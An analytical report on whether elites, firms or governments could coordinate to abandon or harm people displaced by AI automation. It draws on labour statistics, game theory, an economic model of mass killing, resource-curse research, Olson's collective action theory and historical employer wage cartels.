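# Could elites, companies and governments coordinate to harm people displaced by automation?

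## What is the scenario, and what counts as coordinated harm?

Mass displacement is a hypothetical situation in which machines do most work more cheaply than people, so most people cannot earn a living by selling their labour. Employers rehire people after a recession, and after earlier waves of automation people who lost one kind of job could eventually find another. Under mass displacement, neither would happen. The worry is that people would lose power as well as income. A group's leverage is what it can withhold (labour, taxes, votes, military service) or threaten (revolt). If machines did both the work and the fighting, most people would lose most of their leverage, and those who own and command the machines might be able to harm everyone else while losing little themselves. Whether they could act together to do so is a question for economics, history and game theory, the mathematical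 study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

### How far away mass displacement is

The United States, which has the most detailed recent figures, is nowhere near it. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. There were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person in October. Some of the demand for labour comes from AI, because building data centres has helped bring back construction and factory jobs, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

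Layoff announcements give a more alarming picture, but they are an uncertain measure of jobs lost to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons employers give for announced cuts, counted 142,393 blamed on AI from January to November 2026, as reported in the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026). That was about 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. But total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) for the firm. The AI count also varies widely by month, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. It covers only stated reasons for planned cuts, as International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) pointed out. No government agency tracks jobs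 lost to AI, and an employer may find it more flattering to blame AI than weak sales.

Payroll records provide better evidence. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, compared with 15% a year earlier. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The researchers do not claim that AI caused all of this, because the gap shrinks when they account for education and some of the divergence began before generative AI came into wide use.

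So there may be an early effect on one group of workers, but the figures cannot show whether it will spread. They are also weak evidence about workers' leverage, because the unemployment rate can be low while the workforce shrinks. In the United States, the retirement of baby boomers and the immigration crackdown have left fewer people competing for jobs. The rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work. The rest of the argument is about what the powerful could do if mass displacement came.

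### Where the question came from

Peter Frase, an editor of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, posed a dark version of the question in his essay *Four Futures* (2011). He assumed full automation and then varied whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. An equal society becomes communist if resources are abundant and socialist if they are scarce. A hierarchical society with abundant resources leads to "rentism", in which a ruling class lives on rents, or income from owning something scarce rather than from work. In Frase's example, the scarce thing is a licence to use machines that could otherwise supply everybody.

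Frase called the future that combines hierarchy with scarcity "exterminism", a word he took from the historian E. P. Thompson. He argued that a ruling class that no longer needs workers would still fear that they will seize its property. It could buy them off, but their demands might then grow. It could retreat into guarded enclaves, but the guards might one day fail. The remaining option is to kill them. In the 2016 book version, Frase wrote that the poor in such a world are "merely a danger and an inconvenience", a line quoted in Szetela's review. Szetela also observes that Frase had little interest in which future was likelier, and the essay itself calls the four futures ideal types.

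Frase's account of exterminism leaves out a coordination problem that he recognizes when he discusses rentism. Under rentism, he notes, the rich as a class might gain from a tax that keeps their customers solvent, but each rich person would try to leave the payment to the others. Under exterminism, he has "the rich" choose between bribery, walls and war as if they were one person, even though an attack would also involve burdens that each attacker would rather leave to somebody else.

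The 2023 blog post *The benevolence of the butcher* describes a scenario that doesn't require such unity. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. It argues that owners have needed workers so far because machines multiplied what workers could produce but produced nothing without them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any work a human mind can do), combined with capable robots, would end that need. In the post's example, about 10,000 people own all of this technology. They could trade machine-made goods with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would achieve nothing because nobody would want the labour, and revolts would fail because a robot army would shoot without hesitation.

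This arrangement is stable only if the 10,000 keep exclusive access to the technology and none of them tries to take the others' share, which are strong assumptions. The excluded billions could also go on working for one another, as people do now, if they kept enough land, energy and materials. The scenario becomes deadly when the owners outbid them for those resources or seize the resources by force.

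In 2025 the argument about lost leverage reached a wider audience as the "intelligence curse" and "gradual disempowerment". The intelligence curse compares AI wealth to the oil wealth that lets some rulers ignore their citizens. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit without anyone planning it.

### Who would act, and what they might do

In this report, "elites" are those who own productive capital on a large scale or who command a state, a major company or an armed force. Their powers are very different. Individuals can spend money and give public endorsements. Companies can pool the money of many individuals and run the AI systems, but they are bound by law as long as somebody can enforce it. Governments write the laws and control the police and the armies.

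Among the rich, control matters more than the size of a fortune. The moderately rich here are people with substantial wealth but no control over governments, leading AI companies or armed force. Someone who owns a thousand flats needs a court to recognise the title and police to uphold it, whereas someone who controls a leading AI system or an army may not need either. *The benevolence of the butcher* similarly argues that giving every citizen shares in AI companies would only give them pieces of paper, because real power lies with whoever can give the machines orders. The post therefore tentatively suggests giving everyone a fragment of the cryptographic key that each order would require, but it offers no working design.

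"Harm" also needs dividing up. The table lists four grades, with the cooperation that each would need under roughly present conditions.

| Harm | What happens | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Owners stop hiring the displaced, and nobody replaces the lost income | None: each owner only looks after his own affairs |
| Loss of income and rights | Lawmakers cut benefits, narrow the vote or repeal protections | A political majority, or rulers who can ignore one |
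| Dispossession or confinement | Authorities take homes, land or savings, or stop people from moving | Officials, courts and police in many places, for years |
| Killing | Armed forces kill people deliberately | Thousands who obey, and other powers that do not intervene |

Harm is coordinated when two or more actors cause it by adjusting their conduct to one another's, whether through an explicit agreement or a shared expectation. For example, ten thousand owners coordinate if they jointly pay for the repeal of unemployment benefits, but not if each independently stops hiring, even if people starve as a result. Neglect can be as deadly as armed force, but the grades describe what the powerful do, not how many people die.

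Harms lower in the table require more cooperation only because humans still do the enforcing. If an army of machines had singular loyalty, obeying one person or a small group regardless of the law, killing might need fewer willing participants than changing the tax code. The objection that elites could never agree is therefore irrelevant to neglect, fairly strong against mass killing by human soldiers, and possibly worthless against mass killing by obedient machines.

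### Three games

Three simple games cover most of what follows. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

A **collective action problem** is a situation in which a group would gain from joint action but each member does better by leaving the cost to others. Say that many owners would each gain 5 if parliament abolished a tax that supports the displaced, and that a share in the lobbying campaign costs 2. One owner's payoffs are:

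| | Enough others pay | Too few others pay |
|---|---|---|
| Owner pays | 3 | −2 |
| Owner holds back | 5 | 0 |

Holding back leaves an owner better off by 2 in either column. If all the owners reason like this, there is no campaign, and each gets 0 when each could have had 3. The table leaves out the chance, *p*, that this owner's money decides the result. Paying makes sense only if 5*p* is greater than 2, which means *p* must exceed 0.4. One of three owners might well meet that condition, but one of 10,000 almost certainly would not. But an owner who stands to gain more than the entire campaign costs will pay for all of it. The more concentrated wealth becomes, the less the incentive to hold back protects displaced people.

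A **coordination game** is a situation in which each party wants to act only if enough others do, so the outcome depends on what the parties expect each other to do. For example, two security chiefs, A and B, could overthrow a government together but not separately. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| A joins the coup | 4, 4 | −10, 1 |
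| A stays loyal | 1, −10 | 1, 1 |

A chief who is sure that the other will join wants to join too, whereas an owner who is sure that the rest will pay for the lobbying has every reason to hold back. It is therefore stable for both chiefs to join the coup, and also for both to stay loyal. If chief A thinks that chief B will join with probability *q*, joining is worth 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*) to A, which is more than the 1 from loyalty only when *q* is above 11/14, or about 79%. If the penalty for a failed coup falls from 10 to 2, the threshold drops to 50%. A rumour or one visible defection can then be enough to make the chiefs join, although nobody's wishes have changed.

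A **commitment problem** occurs when someone can't make a believable promise because they will later have the power to break it. The owners would face this problem if they offered displaced people a permanent income in return for giving up their means of resistance.

| What happens | Displaced get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|
| The displaced refuse, and a costly stand-off follows | 1 | 2 |
| The displaced accept, and the owners keep the promise | 3 | 5 |
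| The displaced accept, and the owners break the promise | 0 | 8 |

Both sides prefer a kept promise to the stand-off. But once the displaced have given up their means of resistance, the owners get 8 by breaking the promise and 5 by keeping it. The displaced can foresee this, so they refuse, and both sides end up worse off than if the promise had been made and kept. The bargain works if breaking it would bring a penalty that reduces the owners' payoff by more than 3, such as a strike, a revolt or a ruling from a court that can still enforce it, but automation threatens to weaken these penalties.

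Members of an elite also have trouble making credible promises to one another. A ruler who needs the moderately rich today cannot easily promise to spare them tomorrow. This is the basis for the argument that the moderately rich would refuse to take part, for fear of being next. The problem does not arise in a self-enforcing coalition, where no subgroup has both the power and the desire to remove the rest.

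The displaced can fail to coordinate in the same ways as the powerful, because nothing in the tables depends on who the players are. If two cities of displaced people replace the two security chiefs, and each city will rise only if the other does, the same 79% threshold applies. A government that keeps each city ignorant of the other's plans may never have to fight either. The lobbying table also fits a defence fund, except that the displaced number in the millions and none of them can pay for it all alone. Coordination failure among elites protects the displaced only against harms that require elites to coordinate, and even then the displaced may need to solve a harder version of the same problem themselves.

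### The optimistic and pessimistic positions

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an early 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes an optimistic case that power will stay divided. It argues that governments will have many chances to demand that AI systems obey them rather than the companies that built them. Even if governments fail to do this, there may be so many rival AI powers that nobody can get the 51% of powerful actors needed to overthrow a government to coordinate, just as nobody can today. Voters would then still have a say, and they might be far less patient with idle, immortal billionaires than with today's entrepreneurs. A wealth tax that kept the return on capital below the economy's growth rate would eventually even out fortunes. The essay rates this outcome as fairly likely. Its argument depends on elected governments still holding real power when they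 need to act, and it doesn't address how people would be protected if the government itself were the danger.

Pessimists reply that elected governments have treated their citizens well partly because they needed them. The same essay sets out this argument before answering it. National strength has depended on an educated and fairly free workforce, which could demand first the vote and then a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour would remove that pressure. Established democracies might continue for a while from habit, and in a rich enough world even a little redistribution could keep everyone comfortable, but both would then depend on the goodwill of people who would lose nothing by withdrawing it. On this view, it is not very reassuring that a conspiracy among the rich would fail, because the 10,000 owners who trade only with one another can do harm without conspiring. The optimist's 51%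 matters only if doing harm requires overthrowing the government.

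## Would the powerful gain by harming people whose labour they no longer need?

How well the powerful could coordinate to harm displaced people matters little if they would gain nothing by it. In economists' model of mass killing, the most extreme harm, the killers' gain depends heavily on what the victims' labour is worth.

### When killing pays

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) treats mass killing as a choice a government could make by calculation, whatever reasons it gives in public. An earlier working paper with the same title (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) has a simpler version of the model. In it, a country contains two groups, one of which holds power. The other group decides whether to rebel, and if it does, the two sides fight. Whichever group then holds power decides how many of the other group to kill. Driving people out counts the same as killing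 them, because either way the rulers have fewer people to share with.

The government has two sources of income: taxes on what people produce, and rents from oil or minerals. Output is proportional to population, so every death reduces tax revenue, but the rents keep coming in however many people die. The rulers can't keep all of this income, because fear of another rebellion, democratic commitments or foreign pressure forces them to leave the weaker group a minimum share. The size of that share depends on how many of the group are still alive and on the strength of the obligation, *f*. If *f* is 1, the weaker group gets the same amount per head as everyone else, and if *f* is 0, it gets nothing.

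Killing therefore raises the rulers' share of the rents and lowers the taxes they collect. Let *N* be the population before any killing, *n* the fraction of it that belongs to the ruling group, *M* the number of people killed, *E* the rents and *T* the tax that each living person pays. Killing *M* people leaves the rulers better off than killing nobody if:

*f* × *E* × *n* / (*N* − *M*) > (1 − *f*) × *T*

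The left side is the extra rent the rulers get per death. The right side is the tax they lose per death, minus the part they would have had to hand back to the victim's group.

Say that there are 100 people, of whom 60 rule and 40 don't. Rents are 200 a year, the tax rate is 30% and *f* is 0.5, so the 40 receive 20% of government income instead of the 40% that an equal split would give them. The ruling group's income from the government is then:

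| Output per person | Kill nobody | Kill 10 | Kill all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 392 | 380 |
| 5 | 280 | 279 | 290 |
| 1 | 184 | 189 | 218 |

When each person produces 10, taxes bring in 300 and rents 200, and the rulers keep 80% of the total, which is 400. If they killed all 40 victims, they would keep everything, but the total would fall to 380, so they would lose 20. When each person produces 1, the 40 victims together pay 12 in tax and receive 46, so the rulers would gain 34 by killing them. The rows differ only in the value of labour.

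In the middle row, killing 10 people would lose the rulers a little, killing 20 would break even and killing all 40 would be profitable. Esteban and colleagues show that, in general, each death makes the next one more profitable, so the rulers either kill as many people as they can get away with or kill nobody. Outsiders who could credibly stop the killing at 20 would prevent all of it in the middle row, but not in the bottom row, where even the first death is profitable.

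The group in power gains by killing everyone in the other group when *f* is larger than the fraction of government income that comes from taxing people's output. That fraction is 60% in the top row, 43% in the middle row and 13% in the bottom row. Mass displacement would lower it because people would produce little taxable output and *E* would rise. In the model, *E* stands for any public revenue that needs little labour, which would include taxes on machines.

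The obligation to share can make killing profitable. If *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the top row, the rulers' income when they kill nobody falls from 400 to 340, while killing everyone still gives them 380. Esteban and colleagues conclude that outsiders who force a bad regime to treat a minority better may give it a reason to massacre that minority. Proposals to pay everyone an equal dividend from automated production could create the same danger, but only if the guarantee were strong enough to make rulers pay the living and too weak to punish them for murder. That combination would be odd, since a court that could enforce a dividend could presumably also try rulers for murder. The danger is more plausible where institutions are decaying, so that the payments are still going out but nobody is confident of stopping the army.

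If *f* is 0, the rulers never gain by killing people, since they can take everything without doing so. But people who can't sell their labour and have no claim on anyone else's income may starve, and this counts in the model as a case with no mass killing. Rulers who find an obligation expensive can often cancel it rather than kill the people they owe.

Cancelling the dividend would probably suit a small elite better than mass killing. The groups in the model are large blocs divided by ethnicity, religion or class, whereas the owners of the machines might be one person in a thousand or fewer. Suppose that one person rules in a population of 100, labour is worth nothing, rents are 200 and *f* is 0.5. The ruler gets 101 if he spares everyone, 102 if he kills 50 of the other 99, and 110 if he kills 90. He gets 200 only if he kills all 99. As long as the survivors greatly outnumber him, their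 combined claim hardly shrinks. In the model, a tiny elite therefore has little reason for a massacre of ordinary size and a strong reason for a nearly total one. A nearly total massacre is much harder to carry out, and cancelling the dividend would make it unnecessary.

### Does the model fit real killings?

About 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War have killed between 12 and 25 million civilians, according to Political Instability Task Force figures cited by Esteban and colleagues. By their count, mass killings took place in 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 and in none of the 23 wars between states. A possible reason, based on their model, is that a group's numbers give it a claim on a common budget within its own country. People across a border have no such claim, so killing them doesn't increase anybody's share. If that is right, foreign governments that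 taxed the machines would have little budgetary motive to kill displaced people in a country with no AI industry, but those people would also have no claim on the tax revenue.

The 2015 version predicts that mass killings are most likely where resource rents are large, labour productivity is low, institutions constrain how rents are shared and society is polarized, meaning split into a few large groups. Esteban and colleagues tested this on data for countries and for individual ethnic groups, and report that both sets of results confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds and of the other main factors. Earlier studies had found that autocracies were more likely to commit mass killings. In the 2010 version, autocracy stopped being a significant predictor once Esteban and colleagues allowed for killings persisting over time and made simple corrections for factors that the earlier studies had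 omitted.

The researchers use Darfur as an illustration. From 2003, militias backed by the Sudanese government killed between 70,000 and 400,000 people and displaced about 1.8 million, in a region of about 6.5 million. Sudan was becoming a significant oil producer, labour productivity was low, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, which might have given the region's people a larger claim on the oil money. These facts fit the researchers' argument, but they chose the case because it fits, and a government that simply wanted to crush an insurgency might have behaved in much the same way.

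A bigger limitation here is that the model assumes the members of each group "act in a coordinated manner", as Esteban and colleagues put it, so each group behaves like a single person. But whether elites could coordinate like this is the very thing in doubt. In the bottom row of the table, the 60 rulers gain a total of 34 by killing the other 40, or about 0.57 each. Each ruler gets that 0.57 whether or not he takes part, so if the danger or guilt of taking part is equivalent to losing even 1, the rulers face a collective action problem, and the killing wouldn't happen unless a leader could pay or compel people to do it. The model also leaves out every drawback of killing except lost output. It therefore shows that a group could profit from killing, but not that its members would do it.

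The other limitation is that mass displacement would combine nearly worthless labour with enormous wealth and probably a very capable state, and no country has been like that. Countries with low labour productivity have usually been poor, with weak governments. Studies that Esteban and colleagues review found fewer mass killings in rich countries, and one found the highest risk at middling incomes. Low productivity might encourage killing because the victims pay little tax, as in the model, or because poor states can't keep order. If the second explanation is right, the finding wouldn't carry over to a rich automated economy. Oil states are the closest examples of rich countries that don't need their people's labour.

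### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument on oil states. They agree with the pessimists that governments treat people well partly because they need them, and they focus on the need for revenue. A state funded by income tax gains when its citizens become more productive, so it builds schools and roads and runs decent courts.

An oil state needs enough educated people to extract and ship its oil, but educating more people than that doesn't increase its revenue. Economists call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than their peers the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace human workers to have the same effect, but stronger, on every country that relies on it. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to prepare their people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. An automated state might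 also eventually not need the soldiers and civil servants that oil states still rely on.

A common objection is that people will always want some jobs done by humans. Most parents would rather have a human teacher for their children, for instance. Drago and Laine answer that somebody has to pay the teacher. Parents without incomes can't, and a state that will never tax the pupils' earnings has no financial reason to.

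They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In their view, the curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries' budgets start to resemble those of resource-dependent states.

If the argument is right, the powerful would neglect people whose labour they no longer need, which requires no conspiracy. But people don't always follow their incentives, so it matters how the rulers of oil states have actually behaved.

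### What oil states have done

Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms politics at all. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum in particular makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries.

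In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008; published version 2011), Haber and Menaldo argued that much of this evidence rested on a bad comparison. Researchers had mostly compared oil countries with other countries, but Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways, and presumably would even without oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil or minerals.

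Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, then reanalysed the same data, which start in 1800. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced oil curse since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries gaining control, in the 1970s, of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. They argue that oil money helped rulers resist democracy only after that.

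If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the rents. A government whose AI industry belonged to foreigners, or to companies it couldn't tax, would have no windfall to free it from depending on its citizens, though the citizens would have no windfall either. A government that took over its AI companies would be in the position of an oil state after the 1970s. This is a reason to doubt that people will be safe as long as governments, rather than companies, control AI.

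But even the pessimists in this dispute mainly claim that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power, not that it turns democracies into autocracies. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had decades of stable democracy and a competent, fairly honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

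Norway also doesn't fit a simple reading of *Strategic Mass Killings*. If 30% of its government revenue comes from oil, then at most 70% comes from taxing what people produce, and Norway shares public money almost equally, so *f* is near 1. By the model's condition, the Norwegian majority would profit from wiping out a minority, yet nobody in Norway seriously considers it. A material motive can exist for decades and have no effect, because law and ordinary decency keep people from planning to act on it. Neither appears in the formula except through *f*. Nobody knows how long law and decency would prevent such killing if oil supplied 99% of revenue.

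Oil wealth allows autocrats to neglect their people, but not all of them do. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle monopolized the money, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruler had to fear a revolt.

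The Gulf monarchies complicate the intelligence curse in another way. Their citizens receive subsidies, free services and, very often, comfortable government jobs, although the oil industry needs few of them. Migrants do most of the building, cleaning and driving, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they are the large majority of residents. They earn wages, usually low ones, but get no share of the oil money, and the government can send them home when their contracts end. These governments treat citizens better than the workers they depend on, evidently because citizens have a recognized claim on the state and the migrants, who are easy to replace, don't.

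Displaced people could take some comfort from this, since it shows that rulers sometimes support people whose work they don't need. But rulers also decide who counts as a member. The Gulf states keep the number of claimants small by rarely granting citizenship. For a ruler, this has the same effect as the killing in *Strategic Mass Killings*, at much lower cost and without losing the workers. An automated state that wanted to spend less could likewise narrow its definition of a citizen.

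### Wouldn't it cost almost nothing to support everyone?

The best reply to all of this is that a sufficiently rich elite would save so little by abandoning people that it wouldn't bother.

Giving each of the world's about 8 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion. World output is now very roughly $120 trillion. Suppose automation multiplies that output and the owners of the machines receive practically all of it.

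| World output compared with now | Share of it needed to give everyone $10,000 a year |
|---|---|
| The same | 67% |
| 10 times | 6.7% |
| 100 times | 0.67% |
| 1,000 times | 0.07% |

In the cases in the last two rows, the elite wouldn't need to be particularly kind. Someone whose income fell by 0.67% would barely notice, and even a very weak preference for other people being alive and well would be enough for him to pay. The elite wouldn't have to act together either. A single person who owned 1% of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's could support everyone on Earth with about 7% of his income.

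The first row is a problem, though, because generosity would become cheap only after output had grown a lot, and people could lose their livelihoods before then, when supporting them would still be very expensive. If the economy grew by 30% a year, far faster than any large economy ever has, it would take nearly 9 years to grow tenfold and about 18 to grow a hundredfold. At 3% a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 156 years.

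Competition makes the early years worse. Suppose owners reinvest everything they earn and their wealth grows by 30% a year. If one owner gave away 67% of his income, his wealth would grow by only 10%, and rivals who gave less would soon be far richer. If he only had to give 0.67%, it would grow by 29.8%, and he could keep giving more or less indefinitely. Drago and Laine point out that states face much the same problem, since a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. Owners of AI may also have to reinvest more than owners of an oilfield, because a company that stopped spending on better systems would find its existing ones obsolete. Even a very rich elite might therefore feel that it had nothing to spare.

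Government spending also offers some evidence of how people treat cheap opportunities to help. Rich countries give about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid, half of what the hundredfold row would require, although small sums do a great deal of good in the poorest places. They spend about a fifth of their national income on social programmes at home. Perhaps people would give more if they were much richer. But what help costs explains little of the gap between those two figures, and a more likely explanation is that fellow citizens can vote and foreigners can't.

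The table also measures the cost in money, and some of what people need may not get cheaper as output grows. Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land, or around 0.6 hectares per person. If machines produced a thousand times as many goods, there would be no more land than before, and the owners might want the fields for solar panels and data centres. To keep people alive, they would have to give up whatever else they could have done with the land and energy. Better farming technology would reduce what they gave up, and so would moving industry into space. But as long as people and machines share one planet, the share of land and energy that people need could stay at several per cent while the share in money fell to almost nothing.

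How much an owner minds giving up those resources depends on what he wants. If he wants to live well, he soon has everything he can use, and it is hard to see what a second planet would add. But if he wants to settle as many planets as possible, run the largest possible computer, or own more than a rival, he always has a use for more. The argument that owners will be generous because they would give up so little works for the first kind of owner, but it is much weaker for the others, who might regard 0.67% of everything as a very large amount.

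The desire for status could lead to harm even when nothing is scarce. Some people enjoy being above others, and they would lose part of that pleasure if everyone had a comfortable and independent life. This gives them little reason to kill people, since the dead can't show deference, but it does give them a reason to keep people dependent or to attach humiliating conditions to their support.

Ideology is more dangerous. While a government depends on people's labour, murdering them means losing that labour. This restrains rulers who hate some part of the population, though not always, as the killings under Stalin and the Khmer Rouge show. Once the labour is worthless, that restraint disappears. A ruler would then give up almost nothing by helping these people or by harming them, so even very slight benevolence or malevolence could determine how he treats them. These incentives alone don't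 determine which kind of ruler people would get, and the process by which someone comes to control an army of machines doesn't obviously favour benevolent people.

Fear of revolt can also outweigh the saving. If a ruler thinks the people he supports have a 1% chance each year of overthrowing him, he may care more about that risk than about the 0.67% he spends on them. He could respond by treating them better, which is how Eibl and Hertog explain Oman, or by killing them to remove the risk, as in Peter Frase's account of exterminism. Which response is more attractive depends on how likely an attack on them is to fail and whether anybody else would defend them.

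The powerful would probably not gain much materially from harming displaced people in a very rich world, but they probably would gain considerably in the years before the world became that rich. In both cases, a minority of the powerful might want to harm them for reasons that have little to do with money. One generous owner can make up for other owners' indifference by paying for everybody's food, but hostility is harder to offset because a hostile owner who controls the territory where people live can block the food.

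## Can rich individuals and companies act together against everyone else?

Owners who would gain by abandoning or attacking displaced people would still have to agree on who takes the risks and who pays, and each would rather leave both to the others. The economist Mancur Olson developed a theory of when groups overcome this problem. Employers' attempts to hold down wages are a good test of it, because employers so clearly share an interest in low wages.

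### Olson's theory of collective action

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) is the classic account of collective action problems like the lobbying game. A wheat farmer, for instance, has little reason to pay dues to an organisation that lobbies for a tariff on imports, because if the tariff passes he will get the higher price whether or not he paid.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. Olson points out in a later encyclopaedia entry, *collective action* (2008), that one of ten identical members gets a tenth of whatever he wins for the group, while one of a million gets a millionth. Members of a small group can also bargain with each other. If one of two large firms stops lobbying for their industry, the other will notice and can threaten to stop too, but if one farmer in a million stops paying dues, the others won't change their plans.

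Large groups that stay organised usually have what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. Unions have often made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer certification and referrals. Olson observes that well-placed people have more of these incentives available to them than poor people. Physicians and lawyers organised before most workers did, and the unemployed, who have no workplace to picket, are not organised anywhere.

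Inequality within a group can also solve the problem, because one member may gain enough to pay for everything. Say that a proposed tax would take *V* from all owners together, that a campaign against it costs *C*, and that the campaign would raise the chance of defeating the tax by *d*. An owner who would pay a share *s* of the tax gains by funding the whole campaign himself if:

*s* × *d* × *V* > *C*

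Suppose a tax would take $100 billion from a group of owners, and a $400 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth $10 billion to the owners as a group, or 25 times its cost. Whether any of them would pay for it alone depends on how the wealth is divided among them.

| Who owns the taxed wealth | What the campaign is worth to the largest owner | Would he pay for all of it? |
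|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal owners | $10 million | No |
| 100 equal owners | $100 million | No |
| 20 equal owners | $500 million | Yes, if he thought nobody else would |
| One owner with 10%, and many small ones | $1 billion | Yes |

In the first row, an owner who gave $400,000, an equal share of the cost, would raise the chance of success by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth only $10,000 to him. In the last row, the largest owner pays the whole cost and still gains $600 million. The others get $9 billion of the benefit without paying, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". Any owner with more than 4% of the taxed wealth would also be willing to pay the whole cost.

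A dominant owner won't necessarily spend as much on campaigning as the other owners would like. If he owns 10% of the wealth, he stops when another dollar of spending would bring him less than a dollar, even if it would bring the owners as a group nearly ten dollars.

*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) argued that Olson was wrong to treat size itself as the obstacle. Lobbying for a tax loophole costs about the same whether one company or a thousand will use it. When the cost doesn't rise with the size of the group, a larger group is more likely to contain someone able and willing to pay it. If one person in 100 is, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing such a person, and a group of 1,000 is virtually certain to.

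They also showed that inequality reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. If a group needs $125 and everybody would give $5, it takes 25 people. In one of their examples, the average is still $5 but some people would give much more than others, and the 15 most willing members of a group of 100 are enough. In a group of 10,000 with the same spread, their figures imply that the 7 most willing would be enough.

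Concentrated wealth makes it easier for the rich to get things that one person can buy for all of them. It helps less when a project requires everyone's restraint. If 50 employers agree to keep wages low, the richest can't keep the agreement on behalf of the other 49, and any of them can attract the best workers by paying a little more. The employers need a way to punish those who break the agreement. A law can do this, and a few rich members can pay for the effort to pass one.

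### How employers have held down wages

South Africa's gold-mining companies ran one of the longest-lived employer cartels on record. In the 1890s they repeatedly agreed to cut Black workers' pay and then broke the agreements, while recruiters persuaded workers to desert one mine for another. The Chamber of Mines, the owners' association, responded by centralising recruitment. From 1900 a single agency hired for its members in Mozambique, where the Portuguese colonial government gave it exclusive rights, and from 1912 a second agency hired for them in South Africa and nearby British territories. The Chamber also capped the average wage a mine could pay. By the economist Francis Wilson's figures, Black miners' cash wages bought no more in 1969 than in 1911.

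The mine owners had several advantages. A handful of finance houses controlled most of the mines, so there were few parties to watch. Gold sold at a fixed price, and a mine that grew took no customers from its neighbours. But the owners relied heavily on the state. Under the pass laws and the laws on masters and servants, a worker who left before his contract ended committed a crime, which made it hard to accept a better offer. Wages rose quickly only in the 1970s, when the price of gold was free to rise and the supply of workers from neighbouring countries became less certain.

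After the Civil War, planters in the American South had a joint interest in not outbidding one another for freed workers, but a planter who was short of hands at harvest would do it anyway. Southern states punished this by making it a crime to "entice" a worker who was under contract to another employer. *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu, 2010) estimates that when the fine rose by $13, or about 10%, Black sharecroppers became 12% less likely to move. Daily farm wages fell by only one cent, but Black workers also gained less from each year of experience, presumably because they received fewer rival offers. The states also passed laws that essentially banned recruiters from hiring workers for jobs in other states, and the Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1900 (Bernstein, 1996, *The Law and Economics of Post-Civil War*).

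Planters needed such laws, which suggests that their private agreements were failing. The laws didn't end competition either. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), a post on an economics blog, cites the economic historian Stanley Lebergott's evidence that Black workers in the South moved between employers often enough to push up their wages. This is compatible with Naidu's estimates, which imply that a fine prevented only one move in eight.

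In the 2000s, Apple, Google and several other Silicon Valley technology companies secretly and illegally agreed not to recruit one another's employees. In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, Gibson (2024) compared salaries at these companies with those at similar ones before and after the Justice Department began investigating in 2009. He estimates that the agreements cut salaries by 5.6%, even though most of the workers were highly educated and should have been able to find other jobs.

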